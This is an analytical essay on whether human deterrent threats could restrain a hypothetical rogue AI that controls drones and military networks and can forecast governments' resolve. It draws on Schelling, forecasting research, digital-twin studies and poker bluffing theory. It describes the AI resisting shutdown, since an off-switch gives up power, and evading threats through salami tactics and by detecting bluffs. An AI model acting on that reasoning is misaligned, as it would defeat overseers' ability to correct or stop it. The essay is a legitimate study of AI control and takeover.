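# Can Human Threats Stay Credible Against an AI That Can Predict Whether They Will Be Carried Out?

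## What makes a threat credible

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh what the actor gains from it. The theory developed around governments threatening each other, above all with nuclear weapons. In principle it applies to any opponent that weighs consequences before acting, and some security writers now ask whether that includes an AI outside human control.

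Suppose a military AI no longer obeys the state that built it. It controls a fleet of drones and some of the networks that supply them, and it pursues a goal that nobody meant to give it. It needs one large data centre to keep operating at its present scale. Several governments warn it that they will destroy the data centre if it seizes one more military network. The AI predicts these governments' actions more accurately than their own officials could, using past crises, speeches, budgets and whatever else it can observe. The threat will stop the AI only if the AI expects the governments to carry it out.

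As far as anyone knows, no such system exists. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about conflict between states over AI. Karl Mueller's chapter sets aside the possibility that an AI takes over military forces on a large scale and starts a war by itself, which he thinks unlikely and avoidable at least in the near term. The case is therefore a thought experiment, useful because it isolates the opponent's forecast of whether a threat will be carried out, on which every threat depends.

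The governments here are the threatener, and the AI, which forecasts what they will do, is the predictor. Their threat is a deterrent because they demand only that the AI take no further step. Ordering it to hand back the networks it already holds would be compellence, the use of a threat to make an opponent do something or undo something it has done. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the term in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and explained why compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A driver can block a road by parking across it and staying there, but a driver who wants to make the parked car move must drive at it so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a collision. Compellence also needs a deadline, and it leaves open how far back the opponent must go.

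Destroying the data centre would be punishment, because it would leave the AI worse off even if the seizure succeeded. Denial makes the seizure itself likely to fail, for instance by cutting the network off from outside connections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay on a proposal for states to deter one another's dangerous AI projects, gives arming an ally as an example of denial and economic sanctions as an example of punishment. Mueller adds that defenders mostly carry out and pay for denial in advance, so an attacker finds the obstacle already in place and need not believe any promise about the future. Punishment depends entirely on the attacker believing such a promise. Schelling observes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve, since damage still to come is what makes an opponent yield. After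 destroying the data centre, the governments would therefore need something else to threaten.

Punishment therefore depends on credibility, the probability that the target assigns to the threat being carried out if its condition is met. MIRI divides credibility into belief in the threatener's capability and belief in its will. If the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the governments can hit the data centre, and a 50% chance that they would order the strike if they could, the threat has a credibility of 40%. Will comes from resolve, which is how much loss a government would accept rather than give way on a given issue. An opponent can count missiles from the air, but it has to infer resolve. Resolve is the standard example of private information, which is what one side knows about itself and the other side does not.

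### The basic condition

Let G be what the AI gains from a challenge that goes unanswered, and L what it loses from a challenge that the governments answer, both measured against its position if it does nothing. Let p be its estimate of the probability that they will retaliate. The challenge is then worth, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL

and doing nothing is worth zero. The AI holds back when the expression is negative, which happens when

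p > G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If the AI estimates a 5% chance of retaliation, it expects to gain 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so it seizes the network. At 20% it expects to lose 10, so it holds back. A larger punishment lowers the threshold, and a larger prize raises it. If the network were worth 90 to the AI instead of 10, the governments would need it to put the chance of retaliation at 50% or more. This assumes the AI weighs gains and losses strictly by their probabilities. MIRI points out that states are often more cautious than that, and a high chance of failure can deter them from a gamble that looks favourable on average. Whether an AI would be similarly cautious is unknown.

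In this condition, p is the AI's estimate of the probability that the governments will strike if challenged. Suppose that the governments' threat is sincere and the true probability is 95%, but the AI puts it at 4%. The AI values the seizure at 9.6 − 3.6 = 6, so it goes ahead and probably loses the data centre. Now suppose that the governments are bluffing, meaning that they would not carry out the threat if it were tested, but the AI puts the probability at 30%. It values the seizure at 7 − 27 = −20, so the bluff deters it.

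The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a threat's effectiveness depends on how the adversary perceives it. She also expects that better AI forecasts of rivals' intentions and behaviour would make deterrence easier for states, if the forecasts are reliable, because deterrence tends to fail through uncertainty and misperception. Her argument applies to the sincere threat in the example, which an accurate forecaster would have believed, but not to the bluff, which succeeded only because the forecast was wrong.

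The governments cannot look up the threshold, because it depends on G and L, which are the AI's valuations. A government that misjudges what the AI wants may threaten something the AI hardly values.

Schelling adds a condition that the formula leaves out. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes he won't be shot if he stands still. Let r be the AI's estimate of the chance that the governments will destroy the data centre even if it holds back, and suppose it would lose L then too. Holding back is now worth −rL, and the threshold rises to (G + rL)/(G + L). With r at 20%, the AI must put the chance of retaliation above 28% before it holds back, where 10% was enough before. With r at 100%, no threat can deter it. A disobedient AI has good reason to put r high, since its makers would presumably like to switch it off even if it holds back. The philosopher Simon Goldstein,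 in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects the two sides to find it unusually hard to compromise over an off-switch, because an AI that accepts one gives up power it would need in any later dispute.

### Why doubt about resolve has been enough

Schelling began from intentions, whereas military planners traditionally attend to an enemy's capabilities. He held that a government's hardest task is communicating its own intentions. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, he wrote, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. A government hardly needs to say that it will fight for its homeland. If it threatens to accept terrible losses fighting for anything less, it has to make the threat persuasive, because its opponents know that governments sometimes bluff and sometimes make sincere threats but change their minds when it is time to carry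 them out.

Daniel Ellsberg modelled this difficulty as a small game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of his 1959 lecture. The victim of a threat chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept or punish. Punishing usually costs the threatener something, so accepting may well be the better choice if the victim resists. This makes threats inherently implausible, and the problem is serious for the threat against the data centre. Goldstein notes that data centres may stand inside cities, where an attack could kill many civilians, and an AI with drones can hit back. In this respect, the threat looks more like the promise to France than the defence of California.

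Uncertainty has made up for much of this implausibility. Suppose a government would suffer 40 units of harm by striking, and would strike only if its resolve, measured in the same units, exceeded 40. Its opponent knows only that its resolve lies between 0 and 50, with every value equally likely, and so puts p at 20%, twice the 10% that the earlier example required. The threat works, although in four cases out of five the government would have backed down. An opponent that knew the government's actual resolve would put p at 0% or 100%, and the threat would deter it only in the one case in five in which the government meant it.

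Nuclear weapons made L so large that even a barely believable threat could deter. If G is 10 and L is 990, the threshold is 1%. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". The announcement was hard to reconcile with the strategy of controlled and flexible response that his defence secretary had set out less than six months earlier. Schelling still thought the threat was not entirely incredible. For all he knew, Kennedy meant it, and even if Kennedy had promised restraint, no government can guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance.

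Some of this doubt concerns individual people. In her work on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, McDermott stresses that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience, and that one side's leader can never be exactly sure what the other is thinking or feeling. That seems safe to assume of human leaders, but it is an open question whether it holds for an AI that forecasts people much better than people do. The answer matters for two of the four ways Ellsberg listed to make a threat plausible. A threatener can keep the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational itself, but both work only as long as the victim cannot see through them. The other two, binding itself irrevocably and putting up a forfeit, change what the threatener will do when the time comes.

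### What the AI would have to be like

This reasoning applies only if the AI values something that the governments can harm. The usual argument that it would is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and continued existence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) and Goldstein all give this same argument, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence for it. An AI that needs the data centre to reach its goal has a reason to protect it, even if the AI is not conscious. How far real systems will behave this way is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

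Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that the assumption is safe. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, they warn that a rogue AI would have different motivations from the human adversaries defence planners prepare for, and might be impossible to deter or threaten. The argument from goals does not fully answer them, because it gives reasons to think that the AI needs something but none to think that a government can reach it. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to hold hostage, as Goldstein notes, and biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to it. It may also have other data centres. If the threatened one supports only a tenth of the AI's capacity and the rest is out of range, L might drop from 90 to 9, and the threshold would rise from 10% to about 53%. The opening case favours the governments by assuming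 that the AI depends on a single data centre.

A threat also cannot work on a target that cannot hear it, understand it or control itself. Schelling recalled the trouble that Western diplomats had in threatening Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, in the early 1950s, and compared it to warning a puppy that it will be beaten if it wets the floor. MIRI say the target need only be sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits, not perfectly rational. An AI that can predict what cabinets will decide would presumably understand an ultimatum, but its self-control is less certain. Goldstein means his analysis to cover a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones and a union of different systems. In a loosely organised swarm, every member might understand the threat without any of them being able to stop the others.

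The last assumption concerns the AI's strength. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power, enough for cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism. Much weaker systems pose little risk, and governments that can switch a system off have no need to threaten it. Strategic models are also of little use when the AI is dramatically stronger, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power widens. L then falls towards zero and the threshold rises towards 100%. If G is 10 and L is only 1, the AI would have to put the probability of retaliation above about 91% to be deterred. Threats matter in the wide middle range, where Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war, in which two sides fight when they fail to reach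 a deal that both would prefer.

A predictor in that middle range is far better than people at forecasting human behavior but only roughly as powerful as they are. This combination is odd but coherent, since an AI could know to the hour when bombers will arrive and still be unable to stop them. It may not last, though, because skill at forecasting would probably come with other skills, and Goldstein expects AI capabilities to keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps. A threat that held the AI back one year might therefore have little effect the next.

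### Where the threat could still fail

Even an AI that meets all these assumptions might disregard the governments' threat. First, it may predict that they would not carry it out. Human opponents have had to guess at governments' resolve, and that uncertainty has protected governments that would have backed down, but an accurate forecaster would put p close to its true value. That value may be low, because the threat comes from several governments that disagree with one another and take time to decide, and the AI can see both the division and the delay. Second, the AI may avoid triggering the threat. If the governments have promised to strike when it seizes a network, it can take part of one, wait, and take a little more, which Schelling called salami tactics. It then never plainly meets the condition for a strike, so even a high p no longer restrains it.

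## Predicting what a government would do

Before it seizes another network, the AI has to estimate p, the probability that the governments will strike in response. It might know how resolved the governments are now, what they would do in each situation that could follow a seizure, or what they will actually do, including anything left to chance. It could know one of these without knowing the others.

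Suppose the AI learns that the governments would accept 40 units of harm, and no more, to punish the seizure. It knows their resolve but still can't be sure whether they will strike, because the harm from a strike depends on circumstances that have yet to arise, such as how many people are in the building and how many drones are within reach of a city. Suppose it also knows how the governments would respond to every such circumstance, for example that they would strike if the seizure killed anyone and would otherwise only protest. If the seizure has a 30% chance of killing someone by accident, then p is 30%, even though the governments are hiding nothing from the AI. To predict better, the AI would have to forecast whether the accident will happen.

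Chance also affects what governments do. A minister may fall ill, a warning may arrive an hour late, or a government may deliberately randomise its response. An opponent that knows a government's resolve can therefore put p at 0% or 100%, as in the earlier example, only if what the government would lose by striking is fixed and nothing else interferes. When chance does interfere, even a perfect forecaster arrives at a figure in between, which may be high enough to deter. If the threshold is 10%, for example, a true probability of 30% deters.

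### Better than they predict themselves

Forecasters usually measure a probability forecast by its squared error, called the Brier score. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a leader puts the chance that they will retaliate at 90%, the AI puts it at 40%, and no retaliation follows. The leader scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the AI scores 0.4² = 0.16. If the leader had retaliated, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36, so finding out which of them forecasts better requires comparing their scores over many crises.

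If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the average score is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. If q is 40%, the leader who always answers 90% averages 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. The AI answers 40% and averages 0.24, the lowest possible average.

An AI could win this comparison without being able to tell which governments would follow through. Suppose five governments make the same threat and only one would carry it out. Each leader expects to retaliate and puts the chance at 90%, so their average score is 0.65. An AI that knows only that one in five such threats is carried out puts the chance at 20% for every government, and its average score is 0.16. A 20% chance is still enough to deter it, as in the earlier example. An AI that could tell the five apart would score 0, and only the threat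 that would be carried out would deter it.

An AI that predicts governments' actions better than leaders do still may not be able to expose bluffs. To do that, it has to distinguish governments that would carry out their threats from those that wouldn't, and a good average forecasting score is weak evidence that it can.

### Korea in 1950

An AI can tell governments apart before a crisis only if they already differ. The Korean War is a standard reason to doubt that they always do. On 12 January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, said that his country's defence perimeter in the western Pacific ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyu Islands to the Philippines. The perimeter left out South Korea, from which the last American combat troops had withdrawn the previous summer. Acheson said that people attacked beyond the line would have to resist by themselves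 at first and then rely on the United Nations. North Korea invaded on 25 June. By the end of the month President Truman had committed air, naval and ground forces, and the United States fought in Korea for three years.

If Acheson had estimated in January a 10% chance that his government would fight a major war for South Korea, his squared error would have been 0.81, the same as that of the leader who wrongly expected to retaliate.

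The historian Ernest May argued in a 1962 essay that American planners had calculated that Korea was not worth a major war, but that Truman also believed free countries must resist open aggression early. He and many others had drawn this principle from the 1930s, and he had had no occasion to calculate whether to act on it. If May was right, a much better forecaster who studied Truman's view of history might have predicted in January that he would defend Korea, even while Truman's own officials were looking at their planning papers.

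But much of what influenced Truman's decision did not yet exist in January. The attack was open and large, but it could have been a slow infiltration. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council, so the United Nations could endorse a military response. Within days the South Korean army was clearly losing. If one of these had been different, Truman might have sent only aircraft and ships, though there is no way to test this.

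In his 2016 book *Resolve in International Politics*, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer allows for both readings by treating resolve as the product of a person's traits and the possible harms in a situation. The traits include patience, willingness to take risks, self-control and concern for honour. The harms include casualties from fighting and loss of reputation from backing down. People differ in how much weight they give each harm, so the same leader can be steadfast in one crisis and give way in another.

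One leader might count casualties double, while another counts humiliation double. In a crisis where fighting would bring 10 units of casualties and backing down would bring 8 units of humiliation, the first leader compares 20 with 8 and backs down, while the second compares 10 with 16 and fights. If fighting would bring only 3 units of casualties, both fight. A single number for each leader's resolve would not capture how the first leader's choice depends on the crisis. A predictor needs to know how each leader weighs casualties and humiliation, and how much of each the crisis would bring.

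Some psychologists would go further and say there may be no settled weights to discover. In experiments from the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Many researchers concluded that people construct some preferences when they have to state them. Leaders in a crisis can appear to do the same. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike, but six days later he announced a naval blockade.

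The blockade might still have been predictable, just as forecasters predict tomorrow's weather reasonably well before it exists. If a crisis reliably pushes a certain kind of leader towards a certain decision, a forecaster can know the decision before the leader has made it, even while the leader sincerely reports being undecided. The fact that resolve forms during the crisis limits a forecaster only when the outcome depends on small things, such as who speaks first at a meeting or which report arrives overnight. Until those things happen, the right forecast is somewhere between 0% and 100%. The government is then neither bluffing nor sincere, and its threat works if the true probability that it will act exceeds the probability at which the opponent would back down.

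### How people mispredict themselves

Nicholas Epley and David Dunning published the best-known experiments on this in 2000. In one, they asked Cornell students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity sale, and whether their fellow students would. The students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, and 83% said they would do so themselves, but only 43% did. They overestimated everyone, but were far more accurate about other people. Epley and Dunning found that part of the difference arose because participants used base rates, meaning how often people in general do something, to predict others but neglected them when predicting themselves.

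If leaders make the same mistake, an AI could predict their actions better than they can just by counting how often governments have carried out similar threats. This weaker kind of forecasting would not reveal which threats are bluffs. But buying a flower is very different from ordering an air strike, and leaders have advisers whose job is to point out unwelcome precedents.

The economist George Loewenstein described a different error, the hot-cold empathy gap, in which calm people misjudge what they will do when they are afraid, angry or in pain. He and several colleagues, including Dunning, found that people overestimated how willing they would be to do something embarrassing in front of an audience for money, because they underestimated how afraid they would be when the moment came. A cabinet that makes a threat at a scheduled meeting may misjudge what it will do for the same reason,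 since it is calm then but will probably be afraid or angry when it has to carry the threat out.

The gap is hard to correct for because it can run in either direction. Fear of the AI's drones could stop a leader who had fully expected to strike, while anger after an attack could make another strike despite having privately decided never to. Any forecaster, human or AI, therefore has to predict which emotion will prevail, and these experiments don't show how to do that for a particular head of government.

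### Centaur and the missing instructions

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict human choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They gathered records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and turned each experiment into plain text. In one experiment, the text describes a tree's leaves and branches, records that the participant declined to plant it, and gives the points that followed. They then trained an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each human choice from the text before it, and named the result Centaur.

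The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In all but one experiment, it outperformed the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made about 14% more probability than those models did. It also still predicted people's choices well when the researchers changed a story about spaceships to one about magic carpets, added a third option to a gambling task, and tested it on logic problems, which they had left out of the training data.

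In one test on four economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%. Binz and colleagues ran the test to check that the model would fail on behaviour that wasn't human. Some press accounts give the 64% as Centaur's accuracy, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* applies it to the whole series of experiments, although it comes from this one test.

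Liu and Ding (2025) raised a harder problem in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, a critique in the January 2026 issue of *National Science Open*. They altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best. One version had no instructions, another contained only the participant's choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". A model that obeyed this order would have fitted the human data badly. Centaur still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks with the false instructions and with no instructions, and on two tasks with only the choices. Its fit was worse in all three versions than with the original text, so it was making some use of the context.

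Xie and Zhu give a likely explanation in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Centaur gets much of its advantage from patterns in people's successive choices, such as repeating or alternating. When Xie and Zhu removed the record of earlier choices, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks. Another critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that the model lacks basic limits of human thinking, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave in ways no person would.

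The researchers who built Centaur had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results when the article appeared, and they do not seem to have published a reply. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, whom the magazine asked for an outside opinion, thought the critique shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the whole approach, because it covered only four tasks.

An AI does not need to understand why people act as they do to estimate p accurately. If governments repeat themselves, their habits are good evidence. Relying on habits works less well when the situation is new, because there is little history and the AI has to rely mostly on the description of the situation. A threat to bomb a data centre that an AI depends on would be new to every government. Centaur's training data also contain little about who the participants were, so it mainly models how people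 behave in a task and captures little of how one leader differs from another.

### Simulations of particular people

Research on digital twins addresses that difference directly. A digital twin here is a language model that is given a lot of information about one real person and answers questions as that person would. The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which has since been updated with newer models. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys and took part in experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which shows how consistent people's own answers are.

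On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. A simulation given both the interview and the person's other survey answers matched 72.8% of their answers. One given only demographic facts such as age, race and party matched 60.4%, barely more than the 59.3% matched by giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency. However, participants didn't forecast their own later answers, so this comparison can't show that a model predicts people better than they predict themselves.

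The same participants also played five economic games for real money, involving trust, sharing and cooperation. The rich information didn't improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fullest simulation was off by 0.29 on average, while assuming that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average, so the simulation didn't capture something stable about them. These games resemble a crisis much more than the survey does, because the players have something to lose and must consider what someone else will do.

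Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, obtained weaker results over a wider range of questions. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. Twins built from demographics alone scored 0.746, which was not a statistically significant difference from the full twins.

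The correlation across people is the more informative measure for deterrence. It shows whether the twins of people who scored high on an outcome also scored high. It averaged about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Demographics alone gave 0.145, so the extra information helped a little.

Simulated answers can match a population's average and still be wrong about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a set of simulated answers that matches a population perfectly. Shuffling the answers among the people leaves the average and spread unchanged but removes all information about who would do what. In the paper's tests, on a dozen behavioural studies and one on how partisans see each other, digital twins (LLM simulations of individual people) could reproduce average human effects but gave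 little information about which people departed from the average. Newer models and fuller information improved some measures without reliably fixing this. The paper also summarises an earlier evaluation of the same kind of twin, which found 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of what people achieved on a retest, but that figure would not have revealed the problem.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 12 tasks and found a similar split. The models that best predicted individuals were not always those that best reproduced the variety in a population. General-purpose models tended to make people too alike, while models trained specially on behavioural data preserved the variety but often predicted individuals less well. In one task, which is quite close to the AI's position, the model has to predict a person's first move in a game from their behaviour in other games.

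Today's twins are more like the AI in the earlier example that gives 20% to all five governments than the one that can pick out the government that means it. Park and colleagues' survey results show that telling individuals apart in this way is possible where people have talked at length about related matters. The results of their games suggest that this skill does not carry over easily to choices with stakes.

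Both teams also found that simulated people behave more rationally than real ones. In the games run by Park and colleagues, the simulations' choices were too close to the one that earns the most money. Fuller information about the person did not reduce this bias, and training a model on other participants' choices made it too generous instead. Retaliating often leaves a government worse off than holding back, as in Ellsberg's game, so a forecaster that expected governments to be as calculating as these simulations would set p too low. It might then attack a government that would have struck back, which is the worst outcome for both sides.

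An AI outside human control would probably have to work from speeches and other public text, because presidents are unlikely to agree to be interviewed by it. In the closest test of this approach, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the error. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait and tended to pull unusual people towards the average, so they may do worse on heads of government if those are unusual people. But the models were GPT-4 (released in 2023), Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest systems of 2026 could infer from the same posts.

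### Forecasting events and simulating presidents

A predictor could also forecast events directly instead of predicting what individuals will do. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probabilities from people and models on questions that nobody can answer yet, including some about politics and armed conflict. It scores them by squared error, so lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while its panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. The institute extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. Models released since that report are considerably stronger.

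These scores cover economic data and other topics as well as politics, and they compare models with skilled outsiders, not with leaders predicting their own decisions. Forecasters can also do well on many political questions by expecting things to stay as they are, whereas an AI planning a challenge needs to know what would happen after a shock it would cause.

According to The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the CIA spent two years developing a tool that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Its analysts have long written profiles of leaders from secret and public information to predict their behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised it as quick and cheap to deploy.

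He gave no figure for its accuracy. Nover points out in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency also did not disclose what technology the chatbot uses, whether contractors helped build it, or how it protects what analysts type into it. Without a record comparing advance predictions with what the leaders then did, an outsider can't tell whether the simulated presidents predict better than a written profile. A chatbot can convincingly imitate how a president speaks and still be wrong about what the president would do, and the analysts who question it may find the error hard to notice.

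### A cabinet in a crisis

Cabinets rarely face crises of this kind, so skill at predicting what they will do is hard to acquire and hard to prove. In the earlier example, the leader always gives 90% and the AI always gives 40%. If 40% is correct, the AI's average advantage is 0.25 a crisis, but chance moves the result of each crisis by about 0.49 in either direction. The advantage would take about 16 crises to reach twice its margin of chance variation, a common rough standard of evidence, or about 96 if the leader gave 60% instead of 90%. No cabinet has faced even 16 comparable crises, whereas Centaur's developers had more than ten million choices to learn from and test on.

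The record also shows governments' reactions mainly in cases where an opponent doubted a threat enough to challenge it. When a threat deters, nobody finds out whether the government would have carried it out, so forecasts that led opponents to hold back are never tested. An AI might make up for the missing cases by learning from other kinds of decision, such as sanctions, hostage rescues and budget disputes, and a system far better than today's might need few examples. Simulated crises might also provide data, but in Kenneth Payne's simulations language models play the leaders on both sides, so they provide no new evidence about human cabinets.

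Governments are also more secretive than study participants. Park and colleagues' participants received $60 and talked about their lives for two hours to an interviewer they had no reason to deceive. Ministers speak in public to persuade voters, allies and enemies, and voice their doubts in private meetings whose minutes may stay closed for decades. Secrecy may protect a government less against an AI than against other opponents, though, since an AI that has already taken over military networks could perhaps read the minutes too. Even accurate simulations of every minister would not show how the group combines their views.

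The participants in all these studies also had little reason to resist prediction, whereas a government that knew about the AI would have good reason to. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses completely at random can't be exploited, but people fall into patterns. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had several language models play 300-round games against 15 programs with exploitable patterns, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same programs. The strongest models won more often than the people did, apparently because they modelled their opponents in more detail. But the programs followed fixed rules, even when they adapted to the other player's moves, and couldn't detect that they were being modelled. A cabinet could plant misleading evidence, change its procedures, or decide differently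 because it had learned what the AI expected.

Accurate prediction can sometimes be possible even in this last case. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon considered a pollster whose published forecast changes how people vote, and showed that a correct forecast can still exist if the voters' reaction varies smoothly with the published figure. Suppose that the governments would strike with probability 0.6 − 0.5p once they learned the AI's estimate p, so that a lower estimate would make a strike more likely. An estimate of 40% would then be correct, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If they had instead resolved to strike whenever the estimate was below 50% and never otherwise, every estimate the AI could announce would be wrong.

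A government can defy a forecast only if it knows what the forecast is, and the AI has no reason to publish one. But the AI reveals part of its forecast by seizing the network. Governments that know what the AI stands to gain and lose can infer that it put the chance of a strike below 10%. A cabinet that resents being thought so weak may become more likely to strike, but a good enough forecaster will have accounted for that resentment before seizing the network.

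## Bluffing an opponent that can read resolve

A government that threatens a strike it would not order is like a poker player betting on a losing hand. Both succeed only if the opponent backs down. Good poker players bluff profitably even against people who know how often they do it, so an AI that knew how often governments bluff would not necessarily end bluffing.

### What a poker player can afford to reveal

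Suppose there is 100 in the pot and one player bets another 100. The player has either a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and the opponent's hand beats only the losing one. The opponent can fold, which gives up the pot, or call, which means matching the bet so that the two compare hands. A call wins 200, the pot plus the bet, if the player is bluffing, and loses 100 otherwise. If b is the share of bets that are bluffs, calling is worth, on average,

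200b − 100(1 − b),

and folding is worth zero. The two are equal when b is one third. A player who bluffs in one bet out of three can therefore say so openly, because calling every time, folding every time and tossing a coin all give the opponent the same average. If the player bluffed more often, the opponent could profit by always calling. The poker columnist Steve Zolotow (2019), in *Thoughts on Game Theory*, gives the general rule, which is to divide the bet by the pot plus twice the bet. For a bet of 50 into a pot of 100, the share of bluffs should be 50/200, or 25%.

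Bluffing is profitable because it leads opponents to call the player's winning bets as well. Suppose the player bets 100 into a pot of 100 with every winning hand and half of the losing hands. If half of all hands are winners, a third of the bets are bluffs. If the opponent always folds, the player collects 100 in three hands out of four and averages 75. If the opponent always calls, the player wins 200 in half the hands and loses 100 in a quarter, which also averages 75. A player who never bluffed would average only 50, since an opponent who knew this would fold to every bet.

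The mathematician John von Neumann analysed a richer version, in which each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, show that when the bet equals the pot, the first player should bet with the best two-ninths of hands and the worst one-ninth, so one bet in three is again a bluff. The player bluffs with the worst hands because a middling hand may win without a bet, when the players compare hands.

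Von Neumann had already proved a more general result in 1928. In any two-player game with a finite number of choices, where one side wins what the other loses, each player can mix choices at random in a way that guarantees a certain average payoff, even if the opponent knows the mixture. Bellman (1957), in *The Theory of Games*, illustrates this with a game in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match. A player who picks heads or tails at random with equal probability can announce this policy and lose nothing by it. Bellman sets aside extrasensory perception, which he considers unproved at best, but an opponent who knew which side of the coin was coming would win every round.

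The same is true in poker. An opponent who can see the cards calls every bluff and folds to every winning hand. The player who averaged 75 would then win 100 in half the hands and lose 100 in a quarter of them, for an average of 25. Never bluffing would bring the average back to 50.

When a government makes a threat, the bluffing rate is how often governments fail to carry out threats like it, and the card is that government's own resolve. The AI that gave each of five governments a 20% chance of retaliating knew only the rate. An AI that could identify the one government that meant its threat would be seeing the cards. If a government's resolve will form only during the crisis, there may be nothing for an AI to read beforehand.

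Governments can bluff much more often than poker players because the AI risks more to win less. The poker player's opponent risks 100 to gain 200, while the AI in the original example risks 90 to gain 10, so the AI holds back as long as fewer than 90% of threats are bluffs. Also, a poker player with a winning hand hopes the opponent will call, whereas a government that intends to strike would still rather not have to.

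### When the AI can partly read governments

A real forecaster would probably read resolve imperfectly. Let V be what a government gains if its bluff deters the seizure, H what it loses if the AI challenges the bluff, and d the chance that the AI detects the bluff and challenges it. V and H are both measured against making no threat and letting the seizure happen. H is therefore only the extra harm from making an empty threat, such as lost reputation and the political price of backing down in public. The bluff is worth, on average,

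(1 − d)V − dH,

which is positive when

d < V / (V + H).

With V = 80 and H = 20, the government gains on average from bluffing as long as the chance of detection is below 80%. It gains 40 − 10 = 30 at a 50% chance and loses 10 at 90%. The same rule applies to a bluff in poker, with the pot as V and the bet as H, which is why a column in Card Player says that pot-sized bluffs need to work half the time. If exposure encouraged other opponents to challenge the government, H might be 320, and bluffing would be worthwhile only below a 20% chance of detection.

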